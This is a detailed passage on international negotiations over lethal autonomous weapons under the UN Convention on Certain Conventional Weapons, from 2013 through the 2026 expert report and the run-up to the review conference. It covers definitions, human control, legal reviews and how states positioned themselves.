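The choice between them decides which weapons a rule would cover. In 2018 delegations heard about an anti-tank artillery shell that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries. The gun crew chooses the target area, and the shell releases two munitions over it. Each can scan a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. A munition that detects a target fires a metal slug at it, and one that finds nothing destroys itself. Nobody can stop either munition after release.

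| Who favoured it | Description of an autonomous weapon | Does the shell qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The ICRC and many treaty supporters | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Russia | An unmanned device, other than ammunition, that carries out combat or support tasks without any operator | No, it is ammunition |
| United Kingdom | It understands a commander's broader intent and can choose its own course of action | No, it only matches sensor readings to a pattern |
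| France | It has no human control after activation and no place in a chain of command | Probably not, since gunners fire it on orders |
| China | It is lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people do not expect | No, it neither learns nor attacks at random |

The broad description covers weapons that navies and armies already rely on, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles, so a government that adopts it can hardly demand a ban on everything it covers. The narrow descriptions avoid this problem but may cover nothing that anyone has built or wants to build. Delegations could not agree whether existing weapons were part of the subject. They did agree that technical features alone would not settle the matter, because autonomy comes in degrees and differs between the functions of a single weapon. For example,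 a drone may fly itself while its operator still chooses the target.

The word "lethal" caused a smaller dispute. It had been in the mandate since 2013, and some delegations considered it an essential limit on the talks. Others argued that IHL governs any use of force, whether or not somebody dies. For example, the law protects a town's water pumps even if an autonomous weapon that destroys them kills nobody on the day. The group kept the word and added in 2018 that it did not affect how any rule on the conduct of hostilities applied.

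### Human control at each stage

Gill drew the formal group a diagram that divided a weapon's life into stages, so that delegations could say what they expected people to do at each stage. The United Nations summary of the 2018 debates gives their answers.

0. Before development, governments set a national policy and decide which weapons to pursue or buy.
1. During research and development, engineers build in the means for an operator to intervene, and lawyers review the design.
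2. During testing, evaluators check that the weapon can comply with IHL in every likely or intended use.
3. On deployment, commanders set the mission, and only people may change it. Some delegations wanted a communication link to the weapon at all times, even an intermittent one.
4. During use, the operator understands the situation and can override the weapon, either at every step of targeting or at least when it selects and engages a target.
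5. After use, investigators can reconstruct what happened and who was responsible, which may require the weapon to record its actions.

Few delegations objected to any one of these stages, but delegations disagreed about whether control at an early stage could replace control at a later one. The United States held that a commander who sends a well-tested weapon into an area he understands has exercised judgement, even if he cannot call the weapon back. Treaty supporters replied that the facts can change between launch and strike, and that nobody can learn from tests done two years earlier whether refugees have just entered the area.

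The example of the artillery shell suggests that both sides had part of an answer. Its munitions search a small area for a short time, so what the gunners knew at launch is still accurate when the munitions fire. A drone that searches for the same tanks over fifty kilometres for six hours could use identical sensors, but what its operator knew at launch might be worthless by the end. By this reasoning, limits on time and area can partly replace direct supervision. The ICRC later based much of its position on such limits.

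Delegations had also not agreed on vocabulary. Gill listed four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "preserving"), six qualifiers (such as "substantive" and "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (such as "participation" and "decision") that they had used, which combine into 192 possible phrases. The United States preferred "judgment" to "control". It argued that a person may supervise a weapon closely and still misuse it, and that an automatic defence against rockets may carry out its commander's intention better if nobody has to approve each shot.

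### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in Geneva disputed that international humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, but treaty supporters argued that it did not require people to make the judgements its rules on attack call for. These include whether a farmer with a rifle is taking part in the fighting, or whether the military value of a bridge justifies the expected harm to families who live beside it. The lawyers who wrote the rules assumed that people would apply them and saw no need to require it. Supporters wanted a treaty that would make this a requirement.

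Delegations also worried about who would be responsible if a weapon attacked a wedding because of an unforeseen flaw. The commander might have neither intended to harm civilians nor had reason to expect it, and the programmer might have left the company years before. The usual answer was that Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons. But each state reviews its own weapons by its own methods, and few publish the results. Delegations also asked whether a system that learns would need a new review every time it changed itself.

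Some supporters of a ban argued on ethical grounds that a machine that cannot understand death should not decide who dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Human Rights Watch (2016) called autonomous weapons a potential change in the nature of warfare and asked for a sixth CCW protocol to prohibit them in advance. Timing mattered because, as the negotiators on lasers and mines had found, it is easier to give up a weapon before an army has trained with it. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. By late 2019 the campaign counted thirty governments in favour of some kind of ban.

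The United States answered that the same technology could spare civilians. In its 2018 working papers it cited munitions that disable themselves, software that warns commanders of civilians nearby, and better identification of targets. The delegate who presented the artillery shell similarly argued that it has a smaller footprint than a conventional explosive warhead because it needs precision to work. A general ban on attacks without direct human control might prohibit the shell but still allow armies to use a barrage instead. The United States held that a weapon's legality should depend on its effects, and that commanders are accountable whatever weapon they use. It was willing to write down good practice, and in December 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct.

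The benefits of autonomous weapons depended on performance that nobody had yet shown. Mary Cummings, an American engineer, told the group in April 2018 that these weapons could distinguish between targets far better than people could, if engineers first solved existing problems with computer perception. That August, Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at an Indian software company, described otherwise accurate systems that made glaring mistakes with great confidence. Their evidence is a clearer argument for better testing than for or against a treaty.

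Russia also considered existing law sufficient, but it saw little reason for any new texts, whereas American diplomats were ready to negotiate principles and guidance. Russia argued that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, that talk of restricting them was therefore premature, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russian speakers also stressed accuracy. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics professor, told the group that human error caused ten per cent of losses of unmanned systems. The difference between Russia and the United States over new texts became important once the group had to agree on a report.

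In 2017, France and Germany proposed a compromise. They wanted a political declaration that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control of autonomous weapons. They suggested that a code of conduct and a panel to follow the technology could come later. Some governments saw a declaration as a step towards a treaty, but some treaty supporters feared it would become a substitute for one.

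China's position was less close to the campaigners' than it looked. In April 2018 it told the group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The ban would also have used China's narrow definition, which covered only weapons that cannot be stopped and that attack regardless of target. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and IHL already forbids its use. Many observers concluded that China wanted credit for supporting a ban without giving anything up. A more generous reading is that China thought only a narrow ban could pass by consensus, since the laser protocol had also been narrow.

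### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018 and added one in 2019. The annual meeting of the parties endorsed all eleven that November, and the United Nations record of the meeting contains the lettered list. The principles fall into four groups.

Four principles concern human responsibility. People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b). Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command (d), and states should not describe the technology as if it were human (i). Under the principle added in 2019 (c), interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law and may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. These principles commit governments to keeping somebody answerable, but they do not specify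 what that person has to do or when. A government that wants an operator to watch every strike can accept principle (c), and so can one that thinks good testing is enough.

Three principles deal with the law. IHL continues to apply fully (a), states must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal (e), and they should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL (h). None of these principles adds a duty. Principle (e) applies only "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state outside the additional protocol does not take on the protocol's Article 36 duty by accepting the principle. Principle (h) accommodated the American argument about sparing civilians.

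Two principles concern safety. States that develop or buy such weapons should consider protection against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation (f), and they should assess and reduce risks throughout design and testing (g). These principles come closest to practical instructions, but they contain no standard for checking a government's work.

Under the last two principles, policy on weapons should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j), and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with autonomous weapons (k). Governments that opposed talks elsewhere could cite principle (k).

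The whole list applies "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so it binds nobody. Article 36 (2019) noted that it added little to the 2018 version and objected that France and Germany had begun to call it a political declaration, the outcome they had wanted from the start. The criticism is fair on legal grounds, but the principles gave all the main military powers a common text on autonomous weapons for the first time, and later drafts reused much of its wording.

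At the same November meeting, the parties could not agree to start work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported. They instead told the group to make recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty, a declaration or a manual for military lawyers. The parties also bargained over meeting time in these years. For 2019, the group had asked for ten days, one proposal was for five, and the parties had settled on seven.

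### No negotiating mandate in 2021

The group had until the review conference of December 2021 to produce its recommendations. The pandemic disrupted the first round, which ended without an agreed report, but the chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, summarised possible points of consensus. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021), these included a duty to ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the situation in which a weapon is used, partly by limiting how the weapon may operate. This duty went further than the guiding principles.

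The subject became more urgent in March 2021, when a UN panel on the war in Libya reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, might have attacked retreating fighters the previous year without an operator's direction. The panel did not establish that the drone had done so or that anyone had died, but the report made it harder to argue that such weapons were far off.

The group met for twenty days between August and December 2021 under a Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. The delegations could not agree on any substantive conclusions, and the Digital Watch account records that the chair again had to attach his own summary. The last session closed on 8 December, and the review conference opened five days later with nothing from the experts to adopt.

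Treaty supporters asked the conference to let the group negotiate. Russia, India and the United States were among those that opposed a treaty, so the proposal would have failed even if Russia had given way. The parties instead gave the group another ten days and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. Supporters could read the reference to existing protocols as a hint that a new one might follow, though opponents could point out that the wording did not require one.

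### The agenda dispute and two thin reports

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eleven days before the group's next session. When the session opened, Russia refused to accept the agenda and complained that travel restrictions had kept its experts away from Geneva. The chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, ran the last three days as an informal discussion and held more informal meetings on six days between April and June. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the delegations adopted an agenda on 25 July, at the start of the second session, but does not mention Russia's part in the delay.

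One week of formal work remained. Delegations discussed proposals for two days and spent most of the rest on the wording of their report. Its four paragraphs of conclusions list the options under discussion, from new treaties to no legal measures. They also repeat that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and that people who plan attacks must obey IHL, two points that no government had denied.

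The report was short despite a great deal of activity. Damico (2023), in *Closing Remarks of the Chair*, counted ten proposals from 2022 and five more from early 2023. But the group could adopt only what every member accepted. According to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), the second session of 2023 ended in the early hours of Saturday 20 May, after the meeting had excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence. The main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law.

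Article 36 called this prohibition circular because it bans unlawful weapons on the ground that they are unlawful. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) complained that every government had ended up with the position of the most regressive ones. The 2023 report did contain more than its critics allowed. According to Digital Watch's summary, it said states should limit the types of targets a weapon may engage and the duration and scope of its operation, and train its operators. Such limits on time and area could make up for less supervision, though the report presented them as ways to comply with existing law and gave no figures for them.

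### The two-tier approach

By then most of the serious proposals followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. Delegations had discussed a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations in 2018, but the idea spread after May 2021, when the ICRC published a detailed version.

The ICRC wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target human beings. For all others it proposed limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies may use them, preferably away from civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Under these rules, an artillery shell that attacks vehicles in a small area and for a short time would probably remain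 legal, but a drone that picked out individual soldiers by their body heat would be prohibited.

The two-tier approach removed an obstacle that had held up the talks since 2014. A government could accept a broad definition of autonomous weapons without agreeing to give up its missile defences, because a weapon that met the definition might be regulated rather than banned. The dispute shifted from how to define an autonomous weapon to which ones should be banned.

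The old differences reappeared there. In 2022, France, Germany and six other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, which would prohibit far less than the ICRC's list. Argentina, the Philippines and nine others submitted a draft Protocol VI the same year, and it had fourteen sponsors by 2023, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows. China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and defined the unacceptable ones by the same five features as before.

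The United States and five partners first offered a set of non-binding principles and good practices. In 2023 they and Poland presented draft articles that also combined prohibitions with other measures, but based all of them on existing international humanitarian law. For instance, they prohibited weapons designed to attack civilians, whose use that law already forbids. Governments with opposite aims could therefore both claim to support a two-tier approach of prohibitions and other measures. This shared structure made a single draft possible, but it also made the talks look closer to agreement than they were.

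### The task set in November 2023

The parties met from 15 to 17 November 2023 to decide what the group should do next. Russia again refused to confirm the rules of procedure, and the dispute took more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The parties continued informally and agreed on a new mandate before the meeting closed. The mandate's wording had changed considerably in ten years.

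| Agreed in | What the experts had to do | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology | 4 days in 2014 |
| December 2016 | "Explore and agree on possible recommendations" | 10 days in 2017, of which they used 5 |
| November 2019 | Recommend ways to develop a "normative and operational framework" | 10 days in 2020 and 10 to 20 in 2021 |
| December 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
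| November 2022 | "Intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate measures | 10 days in 2023 |
| November 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 10 days a year from 2024 |

According to the United Nations report of the 2023 meeting, the group was to formulate elements that a treaty or declaration might contain, such as a description of the weapons, prohibitions and duties of control. It was also to formulate "other possible measures", a phrase that protected governments that wanted neither. The group had to take account of existing CCW protocols and the parties' proposals, build on its own earlier conclusions, and bring in legal, military and technological expertise.

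Under the rest of the mandate, the group would report to the Seventh Review Conference, due in 2026, and its chair would update the parties every year. The mandate assigned the chair to the Eastern European group of states, but a Dutch diplomat later took the job.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate a long-winded way of saying that the group would go on gathering ideas. It also suspected that the long timetable was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and 164 states had backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons that month. The timetable may well have appealed to some governments for that reason, though the mandate did not prevent talks elsewhere, as the campaign pointed out. The mandate did change the group's work, because the experts had to write down for the first time what an instrument would contain. It did not specify what the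 review conference should do with the result.

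## The text agreed by the Geneva experts, 2024 to September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, took over the expert group in 2024 and inherited many national proposals that contradicted one another. At the second session that year, he suggested working from a single rolling draft that combined the proposals with the group's earlier conclusions. By his count, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript, the group met formally for 30 days, ten each year over two sessions. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

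### One draft, many versions

The draft changed often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version of 26 November 2024, revisions during the March 2025 session, another version in May and two rewrites of the first part during the September session. According to UNODA, further versions followed on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, then drafts of the final report on 7 July and 3 September 2026. The chair also consulted between sessions. On 28 January 2026, for example, he explained his latest changes online to states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

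The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the usual reservation that nothing is agreed until everything is. This made it easier for delegates to accept a paragraph provisionally, since they could withdraw if they disliked the rest, but it also meant that a paragraph could survive for a year and disappear in the last week. The draft looked nearly finished, with only one phrase left in the square brackets that diplomats put around disputed wording. Liu (2025), an outside observer, had warned in October in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the group might not reach consensus, because delegations still disagreed about how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control.

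The last session began on Monday 31 August 2026. On four mornings that week UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran workshops at which delegates applied IHL to realistic combat scenarios. In the meetings themselves, delegations dealt with the definition first, then the human role. In den Bosch circulated a revised report on Thursday and told them they had a day and a half left. That evening they discussed the most disputed paragraphs in an informal session. On Friday afternoon he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and asked everyone back at half past seven. The group officially finished on 4 September, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

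AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday. The following description is based on the chair's presentation, the earlier drafts and delegations' recorded statements, not on the wording of the final report. The UN transcripts come from speech recognition and have no official status, so a quoted word may occasionally be a transcription error. Paragraph numbers shifted between drafts, although the definition remained paragraph 25 throughout the last week.

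### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons linked to technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group calls this a characterisation, which commits governments to less than a definition would. Under the draft, a system still qualifies even if an operator sets the parameters of the target, or if a particular use destroys objects or injures people without killing anyone. Governments could later change the description or exclude certain types of weapon.

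By the final session, the draft's characterisation also excluded systems when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Many armies own "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that somebody has chosen. Without an exclusion, these might have counted as autonomous weapons.

The exclusion caused much of the argument on the first two days, according to transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called it a loophole. An operator's assessment of a target becomes less accurate the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels, so a choice made at launch may mean little by the time of the strike. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair put the words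 "moment of engagement" on the screen as possible wording, and several delegations criticised them on Tuesday. China pointed out that armies have used weapons set off by their victims since the First World War. Nobody can know in advance when such a weapon will go off, so the new condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category. Singapore added that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy will do.

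On Friday, shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. Specifying only a category or class of targets, within which the system determines what to engage, does not exclude a weapon from the characterisation.

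Suppose an artillery unit has a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead. Its software recognises one class of armoured vehicle. A scout reports a column of six of these vehicles driving north on a road. The commander chooses the column as the target, and the crew launches the munition towards it. The munition finds the column and dives at the third vehicle. On the chair's reading, this is not an attack by an autonomous weapon system, because people determined the group of targets, even though the software picked the vehicle.

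The next morning the scout sees nothing. The crew sets the same munition to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours and attack any vehicle of that class. People have again limited the class, area and time, but setting those parameters does not select a target. The software determines which objects to attack, so the munition now counts as an autonomous weapon system.

The hardware is identical in both cases, so the classification depends on the mission. A ministry that buys the munition would presumably still have to treat it as an autonomous weapon, because it can carry out the second mission. The classification of the anti-tank shell that delegations discussed in 2018 could also depend on the mission. The shell would count as an autonomous weapon when gunners fire it at a wood where they expect to find tanks, but not when they fire it at a column they have identified.

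The chair's reading sets no limit on the time between choosing a formation and striking it, which worried Ireland. It also does not settle Norway's example of a weapon sent after three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield. Norway thought these were separate targets, not one group, so the weapon would count as autonomous. Israel argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific targets. By that logic, the weapon would not count as autonomous.

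In den Bosch also recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it to do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to base the test on a system's purpose or primary function. Those proposals might have let a government exempt a ship's gun designed for supervised use, even if the gun could also fire without supervision.

Delegations also reopened the old dispute about the word "lethal". Greece, Israel and South Korea wanted the description to mention "lethal force". Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure, and Denmark observed that IHL has no test of lethality. Several delegations offered to accept "force" instead. According to the chair, capability also governs "the manner of engagement", which suggests that the text kept some wording of this kind. On that reading, a weapon must be able to strike with the required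 force, but a particular attack need not kill anyone.

### Which law applies

The second part affirms that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The December draft did so in five general statements, including that the law imposes obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Another stated that IHL governs all weapons "regardless of the technology used". The chair removed the reference to technology on 3 September, explaining, according to the United Nations transcript, that some rules concern only particular weapons. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, does not apply to a drone that carries explosives.

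The prohibitions belong here too. The December draft banned three things:

- the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with IHL;
- the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, as IHL requires in the circumstances;
- attacks with autonomous weapons on civilians or civilian objects.

Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, and France told the other parties that the report keeps the two-tier structure. Article 36's 2023 complaint still applies, because every item on the December list is already unlawful. The second item comes closest to the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable weapons, but it is tied to existing law because it refers to what IHL requires.

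Delegations argued more about whether to mention any law other than IHL. The December draft required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Bangladesh wanted to keep this wording because an attack that respects IHL may still violate other rules. For example, a government that sent an autonomous weapon across a border without justification could breach the UN Charter even if the weapon hit only soldiers. Pakistan added that some obligations arise before anyone contemplates an attack. Israel wanted to refer to IHL alone, arguing that the broader phrase might bring in duties from other legal regimes.

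The United States proposed a compromise, the rules of international law "applicable in armed conflict", which Britain found consistent with the convention's preamble. On Thursday the chair brought his draft closer to the preamble's wording, and he used the American phrase when he presented the adopted report. Human Rights Watch describes the outcome as a narrowing from all international law to IHL only. Norway had seen less of a difference because it understood the American wording to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Both views are plausible, and governments will probably choose the reading that suits them.

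### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The third part describes what people have to do. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 had told the group that such terms were only shorthand and needed specific rules to give them content. Article 36 thought the rolling text was supplying those rules.

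In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. In the new order, the word "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase suggested a person supervising the weapon throughout the operation, whereas an army might exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the planning of the mission or the decision to activate it. Britain argued that armed forces control weapons in many ways, some of which concern people and some the equipment, and that only the legal judgement has to be human.

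A commander exercises judgement when she decides that she may lawfully attack a vehicle park at night because no civilians will be near it. She exercises control when she limits the munition to that park and to twenty minutes of flight. Pakistan preferred to put judgement first, since the commander must know what the law requires before she can set the limits. It also warned that "control" alone might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the new order and considered the phrase "human judgment and control" already a major concession. It could accept the change if the surrounding paragraphs made clear that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon.

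The next sentence of the chair's proposal, arguably more important than the word order, stated that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", on the basis of the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that under this wording a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith before launch, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Norway objected that the duty to take constant care in attack sometimes requires a new assessment when circumstances change.

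Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore answered with the example of air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds and no operator could usefully intervene. Norway replied that the Irish wording meant that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to act on it at that point, and that this did not demand constant supervision. Israel wanted to drop the determination because, in its view, IHL prescribes an outcome and not a particular human decision.

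The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in a specific attack. On this view, nobody has to watch the munition that searches a hundred square kilometres for two hours, but its users need good reason to expect that it will meet only military vehicles there throughout.

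The group adopted the new word order. When delegations described the result a week later, Italy spoke of control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", as in the chair's proposal. It is unclear from the delegations' statements whether the group kept the Irish clause on capacity. "Context-appropriate" had by then become a separate paragraph on factors to consider, such as the operational setting and the characteristics of the weapon system.

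A list of practical measures completes this part. In the December draft, states were to:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
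- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Delegations disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties or suggestions. Egypt and the ICRC considered every measure necessary, though the details would vary. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time and that the measures reflected what armies already do. Canada, Israel, South Korea and the United States saw them as tools that a commander might use where helpful. The chair's introductory sentence avoided both "must" and "may". Norway called this clever, and it allowed the group to agree without deciding the question.

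The ICRC also asked the group to restore a limit from an earlier draft that would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military wherever it stands, but a school is a lawful target only as long as soldiers are using it, and they might leave after the weapon is launched. The chair had cut the number of engagements from the list, treating it as only a detail of the scale of an operation. Norway, Nigeria and others wanted it back, and Norway considered it one of the most practical limits available. A crew might, for example, allow a weapon two strikes before requiring a new authorisation.

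### Risk reduction and responsibility

The fourth part covers measures taken before and between attacks. Under the December draft, governments should review new weapons for their legality, test them in realistic conditions, train commanders and operators, and reduce bias. The draft covered both bias in data sets and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. For example, an operator who has seen software identify tanks correctly forty times may approve the next identification without checking it.

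The chair said these measures in the adopted text were based on the requirement that people be able to understand how an autonomous weapon will be used and what effects to expect. He had weakened this requirement slightly on 3 September. Under the earlier draft, states had to ensure that people understood the weapon. He changed this so that states only had to ensure that it could be understood, reasoning that nobody can guarantee what an operator actually understands.

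The wording on legal reviews may have become firmer. In December the draft said that states "should" conduct them. On the last afternoon Türkiye listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", and insisted that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Türkiye and other states that have not joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions therefore accepted a stronger verb without accepting the protocol's duty to conduct reviews.

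The fifth part concerns responsibility. The principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines comes from the 2019 list, and the December draft added duties to prevent violations and maintain ways to investigate incidents. If an autonomous weapon hits an ambulance, the army that launched it would have to be able to find out why and act on what it found. The chair reworded some of these paragraphs on 3 September to allow for differences in national obligations. He cut one to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. After the adoption, France said that experts still had to work out how accountability would function in practice.

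### What disappeared in the last week

Several provisions were dropped in the final days. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported wording, but does not specify which state sought each change. The transcripts provide some of this information, although part of the final bargaining was informal.

| What the group removed | In the December draft? | Who pressed for it |
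|---|---|---|
| The duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Delegations that would not accept the word "shall"; the chair did not name them |
| References to design and development | Yes | Russia and the United States were among those behind the changes as a whole, according to Human Rights Watch |
| The reference to international law in general | Yes | Israel asked for IHL alone; the United States proposed law applicable in armed conflict |
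| The reference to ethical considerations | Yes | Israel found the combination with the chain of command confusing |
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No, the chair added them in 2026 | Probably delegations that told him that IHL contained no such agreed terms |

The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was probably the greatest loss, because such a rule takes effect before a war begins. The chair said "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He deleted the paragraph and suggested future negotiators could return to it. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their diversion to other users, and said the subject needed more work.

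Engineers can test to some extent for the four technical qualities named in the last row. A predictable weapon does what its users expect, and a reliable one does so consistently. People can find out why an explainable system acted as it did, and they can reconstruct the steps a traceable system took. On Thursday Armenia still welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the chair's draft, so the group removed that term within about a day and a half.

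The limit on a weapon changing its own mission may also have been removed in the final hours. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, since software might lawfully adjust a mission within limits that people had set. On Friday afternoon, Türkiye commented on the paragraph as if it were still in the text. The following week, France listed such limits among the points that were missing or needed further work. France and the United States both said the same of legal reviews for modified weapons. An army that retrains its target-recognition software during a war would need such a review, but would have good reasons to find it burdensome.

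### What governments said they had accepted

Before the adoption, Türkiye read out a statement that was unusually explicit about the conditions of its consent, and asked for it to go on record. It said that the elements created no new legal obligations and changed no existing ones, and that "must" referred only to duties a state already had under its own treaties. Türkiye did not accept that the passages using "must" described customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It also did not accept that control and human judgement formed a new legal standard or required somebody to control the weapon at every stage. It said that the text could not serve as the basis for a binding instrument and did not oblige governments to share source code or training data.

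Russia welcomed the report at a preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week, but said that its position on regulation had not changed. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring considerable advantages, including for compliance with IHL. It called human control important for compliance, but said each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. The group had spent three years describing such forms and methods, so this reservation leaves little in the third part that would constrain Russia.

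At the same meeting Austria, which wants a treaty, said the result was "quite below" its expectations and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still called the shared understanding no minor feat and wanted the parties to negotiate on the basis of the agreed elements. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. The United States was more satisfied. It praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on the human role as advances, but wanted more time to explain how existing rules apply.

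The consensus stands, but these statements limit how governments can use it. If the text is cited against them, Türkiye will reply that it is a "technical reference", and Russia will reply that it chooses its own forms of control. Austria and its allies can show that every party accepted a description of the weapons, which removes one common reason for refusing to negotiate.

### What was new since 2019

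The characterisation of an autonomous weapon is the clearest advance, since the eleven guiding principles of 2019 did not describe one. China had wanted to cover only weapons that are impossible to stop, and Britain only those that understand a commander's intent. The 2026 characterisation includes neither condition, so it covers a munition that searches an area for a class of vehicle. Governments with narrow definitions made a concession in accepting it, although they kept the right to change the characterisation or exclude certain weapons later.

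The passages on the human role also go further than the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction, which left the form of that interaction open. India said the new elements built on the guiding principles and made them concrete, which is fair relative to 2019. They add less to the group's 2023 report, which already contained limits on targets, duration and area, as well as a ban on using weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The main additions since then are the characterisation, a fuller account of how judgement and control relate, and more detail on the life cycle.

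None of this appears to prohibit anything that IHL permits. Türkiye insisted on that point, and the ICRC, which wants new rules, also said that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing law. They differ on how much existing law requires, and the text does not settle the question. The ICRC acknowledged in the final week that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration for an attack. One army could therefore let a munition search for vehicles over ten square kilometres for twenty minutes, another could do so over a thousand square kilometres for two days, and both could claim to follow the agreed elements.

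## The November 2026 review conference and the dispute over consensus

The expert group adopted its report ten weeks before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, where the CCW parties would decide whether to turn the agreed elements into a treaty. Support for a treaty had been growing since 2023, mostly in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

### Pressure from New York

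In autumn 2023 Austria and other governments proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia's delegate objected that it would undermine the expert group in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The same states sit in both bodies, so the counts differ mainly because of absences.

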